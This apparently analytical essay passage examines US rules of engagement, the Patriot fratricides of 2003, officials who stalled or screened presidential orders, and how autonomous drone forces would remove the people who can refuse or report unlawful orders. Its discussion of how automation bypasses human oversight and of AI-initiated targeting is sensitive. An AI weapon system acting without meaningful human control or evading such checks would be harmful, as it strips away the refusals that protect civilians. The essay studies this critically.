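Commanders adapt the standing rules to a mission with supplemental measures. Each measure has a number that shows who may authorize it:

| Number | Who may authorize it |
|---|---|
| 001–099 | The Secretary of Defense or, for some measures, the President |
| 100–199 | A combatant commander, unless the Secretary withholds the power |
| 200 and above | Subordinate commanders, unless a superior withholds the power |

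Most of the measures are still secret, but the released text shows some powers that civilians keep. Only the President or the Secretary may authorize troops to defend foreign forces or foreign nationals. Within the Department, only the Secretary may approve operations to intercept ships at sea.

A task force commander who wants to use a measure that only the Secretary can approve asks the combatant commander, who sends the request through the Chairman. Operations officers draft these requests with help from military lawyers. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), an Army manual, tells these lawyers to learn about weapons and military planning so that they and the operators "speak the same language".

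A permissive measure adds authority. In one of the instruction's sample messages, a task force troubled by crime asks to use pepper spray and other riot control agents to protect its people and buildings. The combatant commander can decide on the request because the measure is numbered 110. A restrictive measure removes authority. In another sample, Southern Command orders a task force to stay at least 50 nautical miles from the coasts of two allies in a border conflict.

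Commanders at every level may tighten rules that the Secretary has approved, as long as they notify the Secretary, but they may not loosen a superior's restrictions. The released text does not require anyone to tell Congress when the rules are tightened or loosened.

### A restriction turned into settings

Suppose Central Command sends its hundred drones to hunt mobile missile launchers, with nobody supervising them after launch. The commander adds a restrictive measure that lets the drones attack only launchers, only inside a certain 20-kilometer square, only between 2 and 5 a.m., and only if no more than two civilian casualties are expected. This example and its numbers are invented, but they show what a programmer would have to decide.

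The square becomes a set of map coordinates and the hours become two clock times. Even these settings need some interpretation. Jamming can leave a drone several hundred meters from the position its software calculates, so someone has to choose a safety margin. Someone also has to decide whether a drone that begins its dive at 4:59 may finish it.

The software applies the limit to launchers by attacking a vehicle when its "launcher" score is above a threshold. Say the square contains 10 launchers and 490 trucks. At a low threshold, the software recognizes 90 percent of the launchers but mistakes 2 percent of the trucks for launchers. It attacks 9 launchers and about 10 trucks, so more than half of its attacks hit the wrong vehicle. At a higher threshold, it might recognize 70 percent of the launchers and mistake 0.2 percent of the trucks, attacking 7 launchers and about 1 truck. The written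 rule is the same in both cases, so whoever sets the threshold decides whether destroying two more launchers is worth hitting about nine more trucks.

Attacks with very different risks can have the same expected casualties. If ten people are near a launcher and each has a 15 percent chance of injury, the expected harm is 10 × 0.15 = 1.5, which is under the ceiling. A 1 percent chance of hitting a shelter with 150 people inside also gives 1.5, although a commander might never accept that risk. If the ceiling applies to each attack separately, a hundred attacks could harm 150 civilians without any of them breaking the rule. The software can also count only the people it detects, so it may miss a family asleep indoors. The ceiling does not replace the legal test, which compares civilian harm with the attack's military advantage, so two deaths could be excessive if the launcher no longer works.

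Hostile intent is much harder to convert into code. Programmers could score an aircraft's speed, heading and use of radar, but the instruction says that "no list of actions will, in all cases, define hostile intent". It tells forces to consider whether an approaching aircraft is lost, in distress, hijacked or flown by a defector. On radar, any of these could resemble an attack. A commander could avoid the problem by forbidding the drones to fire in self-defense and letting them attack only forces already declared hostile. Commanders might then have a reason to seek such declarations earlier.

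### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Army's Patriot air defense system already relied on programmed criteria to identify threats when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes a semi-automatic mode, in which the system fires only if an operator authorizes it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it.

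On the night of March 22, a Patriot battery in Kuwait tracked a British Tornado descending toward its base. The Patriot's software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, flying straight at the battery. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage. They fired, killing both British airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, found that the programmed criteria were too broad. They covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just the known threat from Iraq, and the descending jet matched them.

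Other failures contributed. The Tornado's identification equipment was not responding to signals, probably because its power supply had failed. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the airspace. They had followed their rules of engagement, which the inquiry considered too weak to protect friendly aircraft. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

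The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile, but Hawley's account implies that the battery was in automatic mode. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic" and found that operators had learned to trust the software.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before a missile fired. In April, radar interference created a false missile track. According to Hawley, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted only to prepare, but he either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which the order had the same effect as an order to fire. The interceptor shot down a Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, whom Arms Control Wonk's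 *Patriot Performance in Iraq* identifies as Lieutenant Nathan White.

In an earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), Hawley counted 11 engagements by American Patriots, so the two friendly aircraft made up 18 percent of the total. The Defense Science Board compared the missile threat with coalition air traffic of about 41,000 flights. The shootdowns were rare relative to that traffic, at about one in 20,000 flights. But the volume of friendly traffic was a danger, as with the trucks in the invented example, because even a small error rate produces some mistaken attacks across so many flights.

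The Board recommended more operator control. Hawley is less confident that supervision works, because people are bad at watching a usually reliable machine for hours and then intervening within a minute. He had warned the Army about Patriot's automatic mode in 1992, so he has a stake in the argument, but the Army's inquiry also criticized the crews' limited training. Identification equipment also failed, so automation was only part of the cause.

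After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defense, and they did not fire again in that campaign. The restriction is hard to reconcile with the principle that unit commanders always keep the right of self-defense. It protected friendly aircraft, but an enemy missile would often have arrived before the Air Force could approve a shot.

### Changing the rules for people and for machines

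Suppose the Secretary now lets forces attack supply trucks as well as launchers. In a human force, commanders and lawyers turn the change into orders, training and pocket cards. Someone may ask whether a truck carrying food to a village counts as a supply truck. A squadron commander may forbid attacks near a market, and a pilot who doubts that an attack is lawful may hold fire. But the process is slow and uneven. Some units may still be using last week's rules, and a frightened crew may ignore the new ones.

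A software setting could reach all hundred drones within minutes, and they would all apply it in the same way. If the Secretary banned attacks within 500 meters of a hospital, no drone would break the ban out of anger or fatigue, so people near the hospital would be safer than if they relied on thousands of soldiers to follow it consistently. But if the drones' map left out a hospital, none of them would apply the ban there.

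Losing the chance to object matters most when the order is wrong. The person who enters the setting may refuse, but the commander needs to find only one other person willing to do it. Subordinate commanders would also lose their power to tighten the rules unless they could add their own limits in the software.

The released text does not mention software thresholds, so it is unclear whether changing one would count as changing the rules. If an engineer lowered the launcher threshold in a routine update, the drones would attack more trucks, even though nobody had requested a supplemental measure or notified the Secretary.

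### Hegseth's changes

In early 2025, during his first overseas trip as Secretary, Hegseth signed a directive that eased limits on airstrikes and raids outside conventional battlefields, according to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*. It widened the range of people forces could target beyond the senior leaders of terrorist groups. Hegseth later confirmed the report and said President Trump had approved the change, according to The Hill's *Hegseth confirms report on Trump easing rules on military raids, airstrikes*.

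In Military Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes*, an official said that senior officers could now strike designated terrorist targets without White House approval, which the official said had been too slow. The article describes a change in strike policy, not a revision of the standing rules. The change gave officers more discretion, but it also meant that strikes no longer needed approval from White House officials who might have objected.

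Hegseth promised "no stupid rules of engagement" at a briefing on the Iran war on March 2, 2026, according to *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026). The phrase by itself changed no rules, and the rules for particular missions are normally secret. Human Rights Watch was more concerned about his earlier actions, which it said had weakened the military posts and mechanisms meant to ensure compliance with the laws of war.

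Three months later, the head of Central Command, Admiral Cooper, reminded his commanders of their duty to protect civilians. Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM commanders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026) contrasted the memo with Hegseth's remarks, but a spokesman called the memo a "general reminder". Such a memo can influence how thousands of people use a permissive rule, but it would not affect a drone unless someone changed the drone's settings to match.

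### The 2026 targeting doctrine

The targeting doctrine of April 2026 describes how the armed forces choose what to attack within the rules of engagement. It is not public, but Bloomberg News reviewed it. The doctrine foresees a move from systems in which "a human initiates actions" to ones in which AI initiates them while people monitor. This resembles switching the Patriot missile system from semi-automatic to automatic mode.

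The document also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and it keeps commanders responsible for following the laws of war and the rules of engagement. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not provide them. The Joint Staff said the revision took several years and pays more attention to reducing civilian harm.

The Pentagon official who denied to Bloomberg that the Department's AI selects or strikes targets autonomously also said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", but did not specify which decisions are critical. If approving a list of 200 targets is critical and starting each attack is not, one officer could approve the list and software could start the attacks. Other people might monitor the attacks, but they could stop a mistaken one only if they recognized it in time. The Patriot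 crew in Kuwait had about a minute and had learned to trust the system.

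## Senior officials who delayed, questioned or screened presidential orders

Rules of engagement offer little protection against a reckless presidential order because the President can have them rewritten. Senior officials have sometimes protected against such orders by stalling, proposing milder action or arranging to hear of an order before anyone acted on it. The best-known accounts concern Secretaries of Defense Melvin Laird, James Schlesinger and James Mattis, and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs Mark Milley. None of them had a legal veto over the President, and some of the accounts have little evidence behind them.

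### Laird and the hijacked airliners

In September 1970, a Palestinian group hijacked four airliners and flew two of them to a disused airfield in Jordan. President Nixon called Laird late at night and, slurring his words, told him to bomb the hijackers with jets from the aircraft carrier Independence. MPR News' *On the death of Melvin Laird* (2016) reproduces the story from Laird's authorized biography. Laird thought the order made no sense because an attack would probably kill about 180 hostages who were not in great danger at that point. He told Nixon the military would do the best it could. "I didn't have a big argument about it; I just didn't do it," he recalled.

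In a popular version of the story, Laird told Nixon that bad weather had prevented the strike. The passage from the biography does not mention weather, so that detail remains unconfirmed. The rest depends on Laird's own memory of a private call, and the story flatters him.

Laird could have argued against the strike, asked Nixon to reconsider in the morning or resigned. He had no authority to accept an order and then ignore it.

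In October 1969, Nixon ordered bombers carrying nuclear weapons to fly toward Soviet territory, hoping to frighten the Soviet Union into pressing North Vietnam to negotiate. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird feared that the Soviets would take the flights for an attack or, perhaps worse, a bluff. He made excuses about exercises and readiness in the hope that Nixon would forget the order, according to an article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear sentences to ponder* (2016). The delay gave Nixon time to change his mind, but he persisted and the bombers flew, one of them coming dangerously close to an accident.

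### Schlesinger and the last days of Nixon

In August 1974, as Watergate forced Nixon from office, Schlesinger reportedly told the military to bring any emergency order from the White House to him or to Henry Kissinger, the Secretary of State. He feared such an order but had not received one. According to Time, which drew on later reporting by the journalist Seymour Hersh, Schlesinger wondered whether a President could authorize the use of nuclear weapons without the Secretary of Defense knowing, and whom the troops would obey if Nixon refused to leave and called on them to surround Washington.

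Schlesinger had the authority to tell his subordinates to keep him informed, but not to make the President's orders depend on his own consent. The article that Marginal Revolution quotes calls his instruction "completely extralegal". Whether the instruction was legal depends on what he wanted officers to do after they had called him, and the accounts do not make that clear.

The New York Times reported on August 25, 1974, about two weeks after Nixon resigned, that Schlesinger and the Chairman, General George Brown, had watched closely for unauthorized orders. But History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media* argues that the story came from Schlesinger himself and that no document supports it. On August 8, Brown sent commanders a message urging vigilance. Schlesinger's message the next day only promised the new President, Gerald Ford, the Department's loyalty.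 Senior officers interviewed more than a decade later called that message "ridiculous" and "insulting".

The Daily Beast replies that nobody would have written such an instruction down, and says that most historians believe Schlesinger gave it. That explains the missing documents but isn't evidence that he gave the instruction. The officers' scorn is weak evidence too, because it concerned the message to commanders, not what Schlesinger may have told Brown in private. The early newspaper report makes it unlikely that Schlesinger invented the story in old age, though he may have been the report's source. He probably asked Brown to watch for strange orders. Nobody has shown how far down the chain of command the request went, and there is no known evidence that Nixon planned to use troops to stay in power.

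### Mattis and the demand to kill Assad

According to Bob Woodward's book *Fear* (2018), President Trump telephoned Mattis in April 2017, after a chemical attack on Syrian civilians, and demanded that the United States kill Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad. Mattis answered that he would "get right on it", according to The Daily Beast's summary of the book, but after hanging up he told an aide that "we're not going to do any of that", as Common Dreams (2020) reports. He then developed a more limited plan. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at Syrian government targets, according to *Trump Says He Wanted to Take Out Assad*.

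Trump first denied the story. "That was never even contemplated," he told reporters in September 2018, according to Rappler. Two years later he said on Fox News, "I had him all set. Mattis didn't want to do it" (Shaw, 2020, *Trump says he had 'a shot' to take out Syria's Assad*).

Trump's admission is good evidence that he wanted Assad dead and that Mattis opposed it. It does not confirm Woodward's account of the telephone call, and it suggests instead that Mattis objected openly and Trump gave way. A Secretary is free to object and to offer another plan, but telling the President one thing and an aide the opposite would have been deception. Even in Woodward's version, Trump still had to approve the missile strike, so he had a chance to insist on something harsher.

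### Milley's calls to China and the meeting on launch procedures

Milley's case has the fullest record, because he explained himself to Congress in testimony and a memorandum. He spoke by telephone with his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, on October 30, 2020, and again on January 8, 2021, two days after a crowd of Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol.

Milley told senators that intelligence had shown that China was worried about an American attack, according to Rev's *Gen. Mark Milley Testimony on Calls with China Transcript*. He was certain that Trump did not intend to attack, and he said Secretary of Defense Mark Esper had directed him to tell the Chinese so. Eight people sat in on the October call. Eleven attended the January call, which China had requested and a civilian Pentagon official had helped arrange. Milley said he told the Secretary of State and the White House chief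 of staff about it soon afterward, and then briefed Esper's successor, Acting Secretary Christopher Miller.

Woodward and Robert Costa gave a more alarming account in *Peril* (2021). They called the conversations secret and claimed that Milley had promised to warn China if he was ordered to attack, according to DW's *US General defends calls with Chinese military* (2021). Milley told a House committee that he would not "tip off any enemy", Task & Purpose reports. It is hard to call the conversations secret when so many people were listening, but their presence doesn't show what he said about a warning.

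Richard Kohn, a critic of the Chairman's growing influence, told PolitiFact that the calls themselves fell within established practice and that he knew of no written rules for them. A promise to warn a rival of an attack would be much harder to defend, because it could lead to American deaths and thwart the President's decision.

Later on January 8, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi asked Milley whether Trump could launch nuclear weapons. Milley replied that only the President can authorize a launch but "doesn't launch them alone", as he wrote in his memorandum to Congress, *General Milley's 8 January phone call with Speaker Pelosi* (2021). He then called in the Vice Chairman, the watch officer of the National Military Command Center and several senior staff officers.

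Milley maintains that he only reminded the officers of existing procedures, and a statement by the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2021) describes the meeting the same way. In Woodward and Costa's version, he told the officers to consult him before acting on any order to attack. He had each of them agree aloud and considered their answers "an oath", according to The Japan Times (2021).

The two versions differ less than they seem to, because existing procedures already included the Chairman. Milley acknowledged being outside the chain of command but described himself as part of a "chain of communication". Under a plan Trump had signed, orders to combatant commanders went through the Chairman "unless otherwise directed". A nuclear order also required a conference, including the Secretary, the Chairman and a lawyer, to verify it and discuss its legality and proportionality.

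An officer who called Milley about a launch order would therefore have been following the President's own rules. But Trump could have ordered officers to bypass Milley, who would then have had no right to be consulted. An officer who still waited for him would have been disobeying the President. No such order came, and neither account explains what Milley expected the officers to do if it had.

### Influence without a veto

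These officials could affect an order because the President could not carry it out alone. Nixon did not directly control the jets on the Independence. If he had called the ship's captain, the captain would probably have called an admiral, and the admiral would have called Laird. Schlesinger and Milley wanted to be sure they would get such a call. Officials can screen an order this way only if it passes through other people and the officials learn of it early enough to act before it takes effect.

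Defenders of the practice can argue that it often serves the President. An angry remark late at night may not be a decision, and an official who waits until morning may be doing what the President would want. Trump said in 2020 that he did not regret leaving Assad alive. A mistaken delay can also be easier to undo than a mistaken action, since a President can repeat an order to bomb an airfield the next day but cannot bring dead hostages back to life.

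Insisting on procedure is even more defensible, because officers who follow a President's signed rules for verifying orders are obeying a decision he made calmly about how to treat a sudden order. Officers also swear to support the Constitution, as Milley reminded the senators, and an order to surround Washington from a President who had lost office would not come from a lawful commander in chief.

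Critics answer that the public elected Nixon and Trump, not the people who worked around them. Feaver's principle that civilians have "the right to be wrong" includes the right to order a foolish airstrike, and his model counts foot-dragging like Laird's as shirking. Even as civilians, Laird, Schlesinger and Mattis were subordinates who owed the President obedience or a resignation. The Twenty-fifth Amendment also provides an open procedure for removing power from a President who cannot do the job, which requires the Vice President and a majority of the Cabinet. A Secretary who privately decides that the President is unfit has skipped that procedure. Milley himself testified that he was not qualified to judge Trump's mental health.

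The same methods would work against a wise order. If a President ordered a ceasefire, a Secretary who wanted the war to continue could do exactly what Laird did, promising to do his best and then doing nothing. Stories that celebrate Laird may encourage such conduct among officers. The veterans' survey that Brooks cites suggests that some already approve of resisting an order they think unwise.

Defenders of these officials are right that they may ask a President to confirm an order, but critics are right to object when officials conceal what they are doing. An official who asks "Do you still want this?" leaves the decision with the President. Laird, by his own account, took the decision away from Nixon and let him believe otherwise, because he thought the order foolish rather than unlawful. Milley's conduct is defensible if his account of it is accurate. Schlesinger's is defensible only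 if he meant to confirm orders rather than block them. Secrecy also does harm because Congress has little reason to improve the law if it believes that sensible people will quietly intervene.

### Holsey's departure and the boat strikes

Admiral Alvin Holsey is the clearest recent candidate for such a case. He led Southern Command, which covers Central and South America and the Caribbean, when the United States began attacking boats in September 2025 that it accused of carrying drugs. He announced in mid-October that he would leave, and he stepped down in December, about two years early. Neither he nor Hegseth gave a public reason at the time (Dawn, *Donovan named as new head of US forces in Latin America*, 2025), and Holsey had still not publicly explained his departure by September 2026 (Lawrence, *Ex-military officials raise alarm over leadership departures from the Pentagon*, 2026).

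All accounts of Holsey's motives come from other people. Two sources told the New York Times that he had raised concerns about the mission and the attacks, and CNN reported that he had privately questioned their legality. MS NOW relayed both reports in *Key U.S. admiral parts ways with Hegseth’s Pentagon amid controversial boat strikes* but could not verify them. Stewart's Reuters report cited five unnamed sources for a somewhat different claim, that Hegseth pushed Holsey out. Two of them described Hegseth as frustrated with Southern Command while he was trying to expand operations in the region.

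Holsey reportedly denied any connection, insisting in a closed meeting with senior lawmakers that his decision was personal (Stars and Stripes, 2025). The public learned of this denial from Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, not from Holsey. The reports make it plausible that Holsey questioned the strikes, but they do not show that he refused or delayed an order.

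If he did object, it did not stop the campaign. His successor, General Francis Donovan, told Congress in March 2026 that boat strikes "aren't the answer". Southern Command carried out at least nine more in just over a month, according to Duffy's *The U.S. is still killing people at sea. It must explain why* (2026). The total may have reached 78 by September 19, 2026, although counts vary, according to MarineLink's *Recent Changes in U.S. At-Sea Interdiction of Illicit Narcotics*.

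The first attack, on September 2, 2025, is a stronger warning against relying on people to object. It left two survivors clinging to the wreckage. Before ordering another strike, Admiral Frank Bradley consulted Colonel Cara Hamaguchi, the top lawyer at Joint Special Operations Command, according to *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (Turse, 2025). Bradley told lawmakers in a classified session that she had judged the strike lawful and that nobody in the room objected, according to an unnamed lawmaker cited in NextShark's *Military lawyer’s role in Caribbean strike comes under scrutiny*. The second strike killed both men. The attacks took about 45 minutes, so the people involved knew what was about to happen and had time to object. Four former military lawyers later disputed the argument that the men's gestures were not a surrender.

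The evidence that officials resisted a possible invasion of Greenland is weaker. Mint's *Trump to invade Greenland soon* repeats a Daily Mail report from January 2026 that the Joint Chiefs called such a plan illegal and tried to "distract" Trump with less controversial operations. If true, this would resemble how Mattis substituted a missile strike for an assassination, but the claim rests on one newspaper's unnamed sources.

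Officials may also keep quiet if they expect to lose their posts. CBS News' *Here are the military and civilian leaders who've been fired, forced out* counts at least 20 generals, admirals and civilian defense leaders who have left or lost their jobs under Hegseth. The Pentagon denies firing any general or admiral for raising concerns. Retired admiral William McRaven argues that the dismissals may make senior officers too cautious to give their best advice, according to The National Memo's *Retired Military Leaders Warn*.

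### Screening an order to an automated force

None of these cases involved an autonomous force, so applying their lessons to one requires inference. If the Independence had carried armed drones in 1970, and Nixon could have sent them orders through a program at the White House, he could have told an aide to enter the airfield as the target, and the drones would have launched ten minutes later. The order would not have passed through Laird, an admiral or a pilot. Laird would have learned of the attack only after it was over, unless the aide had telephoned him.

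Laird's method would fail even if the order did go through him. He could promise to do his best because Nixon had no quick way to see what the carrier was doing. With a display showing the position of every drone, a President would see within minutes that nothing had launched. Critics of informal screening would welcome this because it makes deceiving the President harder. But a Secretary who only wanted to ask for confirmation would also have less time to do so.

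People would still have to do some of the work. The hijackers had only just landed in Jordan, so analysts would need to find the planes and work out where the hostages were. Someone would load current maps onto the drones and train their software to recognize the target. Crews would bring the ship within range and arm the drones. This could take hours or days, and any of the people involved might call the Secretary's office.

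They could report only a limited amount, because they would see the preparations but not necessarily the order. Arming drones for an exercise looks much like arming them for an attack. Much of the work can also happen long before anyone gives an order. If a drone unit stands ready near a missile battery that analysts mapped last year, a President who wants to destroy the battery needs no new target data or deliveries. The same is true of a government building in Washington, because its location is fixed and public.

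Screening would therefore work best against an attack on a new or distant target, and worst against a fixed target close to drones that are already armed. It would also work better against a long campaign than against a first strike, because a unit that uses up its drones in one attack needs replacements, and the people who supply them will by then know what the drones are for. But people may not object even when they have the knowledge and time to do so, as the boat strikes showed.

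The Secretary might still learn of a direct order if the software automatically notified his office and nobody at the White House could switch the notice off. Otherwise, whoever entered the order would be the last person able to warn him. Nixon would have needed a carrier's officers and pilots to cooperate, and any of them could have asked whether the Secretary knew, whereas a President with a drone force might need only one loyal aide.

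## What changes when an order needs few people to carry it out

Everyone in uniform has a legal duty to obey lawful orders and to refuse plainly criminal ones. The protection this duty gives depends on how many people it takes to carry out an order.

### Lawful orders and manifestly unlawful ones

The Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the armed forces, punishes disobedience only if the order was lawful. Article 90 covers willful disobedience of a superior commissioned officer and allows a death sentence in wartime. Article 92 covers failure to obey lawful general orders and regulations, and other lawful orders that a service member knows of and has a duty to obey. Military courts presume that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, so a soldier who refuses one as unlawful risks conviction if he is wrong. The presumption does not cover an order to commit an obvious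 crime, such as shooting prisoners.

A soldier who obeys an unlawful order can plead that he was following orders, but the defense fails if he knew the order was unlawful or if a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known. In the leading case, Lieutenant William Calley's platoon took part in killing hundreds of unarmed villagers at My Lai, South Vietnam, in March 1968. Calley said his captain had ordered the killings, which the captain denied. A court-martial convicted Calley in 1971 of murdering at least 22 people. The Court of Military Appeals upheld the conviction in 1973, reasoning that anyone of ordinary sense would have recognized an order to kill unresisting captives as illegal.

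Soldiers are "not trained in legal nuances, and they are conditioned to obey", according to Talking Points Memo's *Majority of US Troops Surveyed Say They’re Aware of Their Duty*, yet prosecutors can charge them for obeying a manifestly unlawful order. The duty to refuse is also clearer for atrocities than for an orderly seizure of power. A private told to shoot a prisoner knows enough to refuse. But if his battalion closes the Capitol to prevent a vote, he may be told only to block a road, and because he cannot tell whether the reason is a bomb threat, the law gives him every reason to obey.

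### What troops say they would do

UMass Amherst (2025) reported that 80 percent of the 818 active-duty service members polled by its Human Security Lab understood their duty to uphold the Constitution, human rights and humanitarian law even against orders. Only 9 percent said they would obey any order, according to The College Fix's *Taking cue from congressional Dems, UMass scholars ponder legality of Trump military*.

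The researchers also asked troops to answer in their own words. Asia Times' *When US troops refuse illegal commands* (2025) reports that just over 40 percent gave specific examples of orders they would feel compelled to disobey. The most common example, in 26 percent of responses, was harming civilians, and another 15 percent named other violations such as torturing prisoners, though these are mostly easy cases to judge. More respondents mentioned international law than US law as their standard of illegality, according to Good Good Good's *4 out of 5 US troops surveyed understand their duty to disobey*, and some expected new American laws to permit illegal acts. A soldier who reasons that way might refuse an order that a court-martial would consider lawful.

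In a random sample of this size, the margin of error for the 80 percent figure would be only about three points either way. A much larger source of doubt is that survey answers may not predict whether troops would defy a commander. Charli Carpenter, who directs the lab, called whether troops would actually disobey "a murkier question" in a column quoted in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*.

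### The November 2025 video

On November 18, 2025, six Democratic members of Congress, all with military or intelligence backgrounds, released a 90-second video. They told the troops "You can refuse illegal orders" and "You must refuse illegal orders" (Carpenter and Santoso, *Just follow orders or obey the law?*). At the time, the boat strikes were under way and the President had sent National Guard troops into several cities.

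Trump called the lawmakers' video "SEDITIOUS BEHAVIOR, punishable by DEATH!" Hegseth wrote that it "sows doubt and confusion", in a post quoted in Comic Sands' *Mark Kelly Speaks Out In Blistering Video After Judge Rules Pete Hegseth*. Hegseth's complaint has some substance. The lawmakers did not identify an illegal order, and one of them said she was not aware of any, according to The College Fix. A soldier who took the video as a hint about current operations could have refused a lawful order and gone to prison for it. Still, the lawmakers were repeating the law as the service academies teach it.

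Of the six lawmakers, Hegseth pursued only Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain. He said only Kelly had formally retired from the military and so remained under the Pentagon's jurisdiction, according to Fox News' *Federal judge blocks Pentagon from demoting Mark Kelly over controversial military video*. He censured Kelly on January 5, 2026, and began a review that could reduce Kelly's retired rank and pay. Federal prosecutors also tried to indict all six lawmakers, but a grand jury refused on February 10. The prosecutors wanted to charge the lawmakers with interfering with the loyalty, morale or discipline of the armed forces, according to an unnamed Reuters source cited in ČT24's *Soudce zablokoval snahu Pentagonu degradovat Kellyho kvůli videovzkazu vojákům*.

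Two days later, Judge Richard Leon blocked the Pentagon from punishing Kelly while Kelly's lawsuit continued. The government had relied on *Parker v. Levy*, a 1974 Supreme Court decision that upheld the court-martial of an Army captain who had refused to train Special Forces medics and publicly criticized the Vietnam War. Leon found no precedent for applying such limits on speech to retirees, and thought they had even less force against a member of Congress, according to Reason (2026).

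At the appeal hearing on May 7, the government's lawyer conceded that Kelly had never told anyone to disobey lawful orders, but argued that Hegseth had inferred this meaning from a pattern of public statements (Law&Crime, *Astounded judges force DOJ lawyer to concede that Sen. Kelly never said*). Two of the three judges seemed ready to reject the appeal (Cole, 2026, *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth’s bid to punish Mark Kelly*). The appeal was still pending in mid-November (*Hegseth ouster stalls, but Kelly feud goes on*).

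Kelly has won a temporary order protecting his speech. The government's case has rested on what he meant, and it has not claimed that troops must obey illegal orders. The ruling gives little help to people on active duty, who would have to refuse such orders. *Parker v. Levy* still applies to them, so an officer who urged colleagues to refuse particular orders could face a court-martial, which Kelly does not face for now.

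### Coups as coordination games

It matters whether troops discuss refusing an order, because each one's choice depends on what the others will do. The political scientist Naunihal Singh based his account of military coups, *Seizing Power* (2014), on this point. He argued that most officers in a coup care less about which side deserves to win than about being on the winning side and not having to fight their comrades.

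Suppose two regiments are stationed in a capital when plotters announce a new government. If both regiments back the same side, that side wins without a battle. If they back different sides, they have to fight each other, which is the worst outcome for both commanders. So each commander tries to guess the other's choice, and one who dislikes the plotters may join them because he expects the other to. This is a coordination game, in which people do best by matching one another's choices. In Singh's account, plotters seize broadcasting stations to present their victory as already certain, because the coup will succeed if enough officers believe them.

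The plotters behind the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 failed despite starting from a strong position. They included the Soviet vice president, the defense minister and the head of the KGB, the security service. They confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea on August 18 and sent tanks into Moscow the next day. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, climbed onto a tank outside the Russian parliament and denounced them. Soviet television broadcast some of his defiance that evening, and officers across the country learned from it that the outcome was still open.

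Crowds gathered to protect the parliament, and some tank crews went over to Yeltsin. The plotters prepared to storm the building on the night of August 20, but generals hesitated and members of the KGB's elite Alpha unit balked at taking part. Three civilians died in a clash with armored vehicles nearby. The assault never took place, and on August 21 the defense minister ordered the troops out of the city. The plotters controlled the top of the chain of command and had far more weapons than the people in the parliament, but they could not get enough of their subordinates to use them.

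Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found a similar pattern in popular uprisings. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), they compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of them against governments or occupiers. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded about 53 percent of the time and the violent ones about 26 percent. Part of their explanation is that soldiers and police are more likely to stop obeying a government when they face a large unarmed crowd that may include their neighbors. Cause and effect are hard to separate, since soldiers may also abandon a government when they see it losing. But that would still fit Singh's account, in which expecting defeat helps cause it.

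### The arithmetic of refusal

A simple model shows how much the number of people can matter. Suppose an unlawful order needs all of *n* people to cooperate, and each independently refuses with probability *p*. The chance that all of them obey is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance that someone stops the order is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

People also make mistakes, so suppose each of them wrongly refuses a lawful order 1 percent of the time. If each refuses an unlawful order 20 percent of the time, the results are:

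| People who must all cooperate | Unlawful orders stopped | Lawful orders blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% |
| 2 | 36% | 2% |
| 10 | 89% | 10% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% |

The probabilities in the table are invented, and real ones cannot be derived from the troop survey. The table still illustrates how the protection also blocks lawful orders. Ten people stop most unlawful orders, but they also block about one lawful order in ten. No army could fight if any one of a hundred people could cancel an attack.

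Real armies avoid this problem by replacing people who refuse. In 1989, the commander of China's 38th Group Army refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, so his superiors replaced him and the army went in. At My Lai, several soldiers refused to shoot villagers, but others shot them. If any eight of the ten people in the model can do the job, it takes three refusals to stop an order. The chance of stopping an unlawful order then falls from 89 percent to 32 percent, and the chance of stopping a lawful one falls to about 0.01 percent.

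A large group is much better at stopping unlawful orders while letting lawful ones through if individuals are replaceable. If an order needs 91 of 100 people, ten refusals stop it. With the same probabilities, refusals would stop 99.8 percent of unlawful orders and fewer than one in a million lawful ones. Unlike a group of two, a large force can both carry out an order despite a few mistaken refusals and stop a leader whom many of its members think is breaking the law.

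A leader who needs only two people to carry out an order can look for loyalists, while one who needs ten thousand soldiers must take most of them as they come. Suppose either of the two can stop the order by refusing, and they decide independently. If each would refuse 20 percent of the time, the chance that the order is stopped is 36 percent. With loyalists who would each refuse only 2 percent of the time, it falls to about 4 percent.

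In the model so far, people decide independently, but in Moscow they did not. Suppose the ten people decide in turn, and once one has openly refused, each later person refuses with probability 0.6 instead of 0.2. If it still takes three refusals to stop the order, the chance of stopping it rises from 32 percent to about 76 percent. Obedience can also spread. If everyone else follows the first person's choice, ten people stop the order only 20 percent of the time, the same as one person. Reportedly, nobody in the room objected before the second boat strike of September 2025, and the officers there may have reassured one another by their silence.

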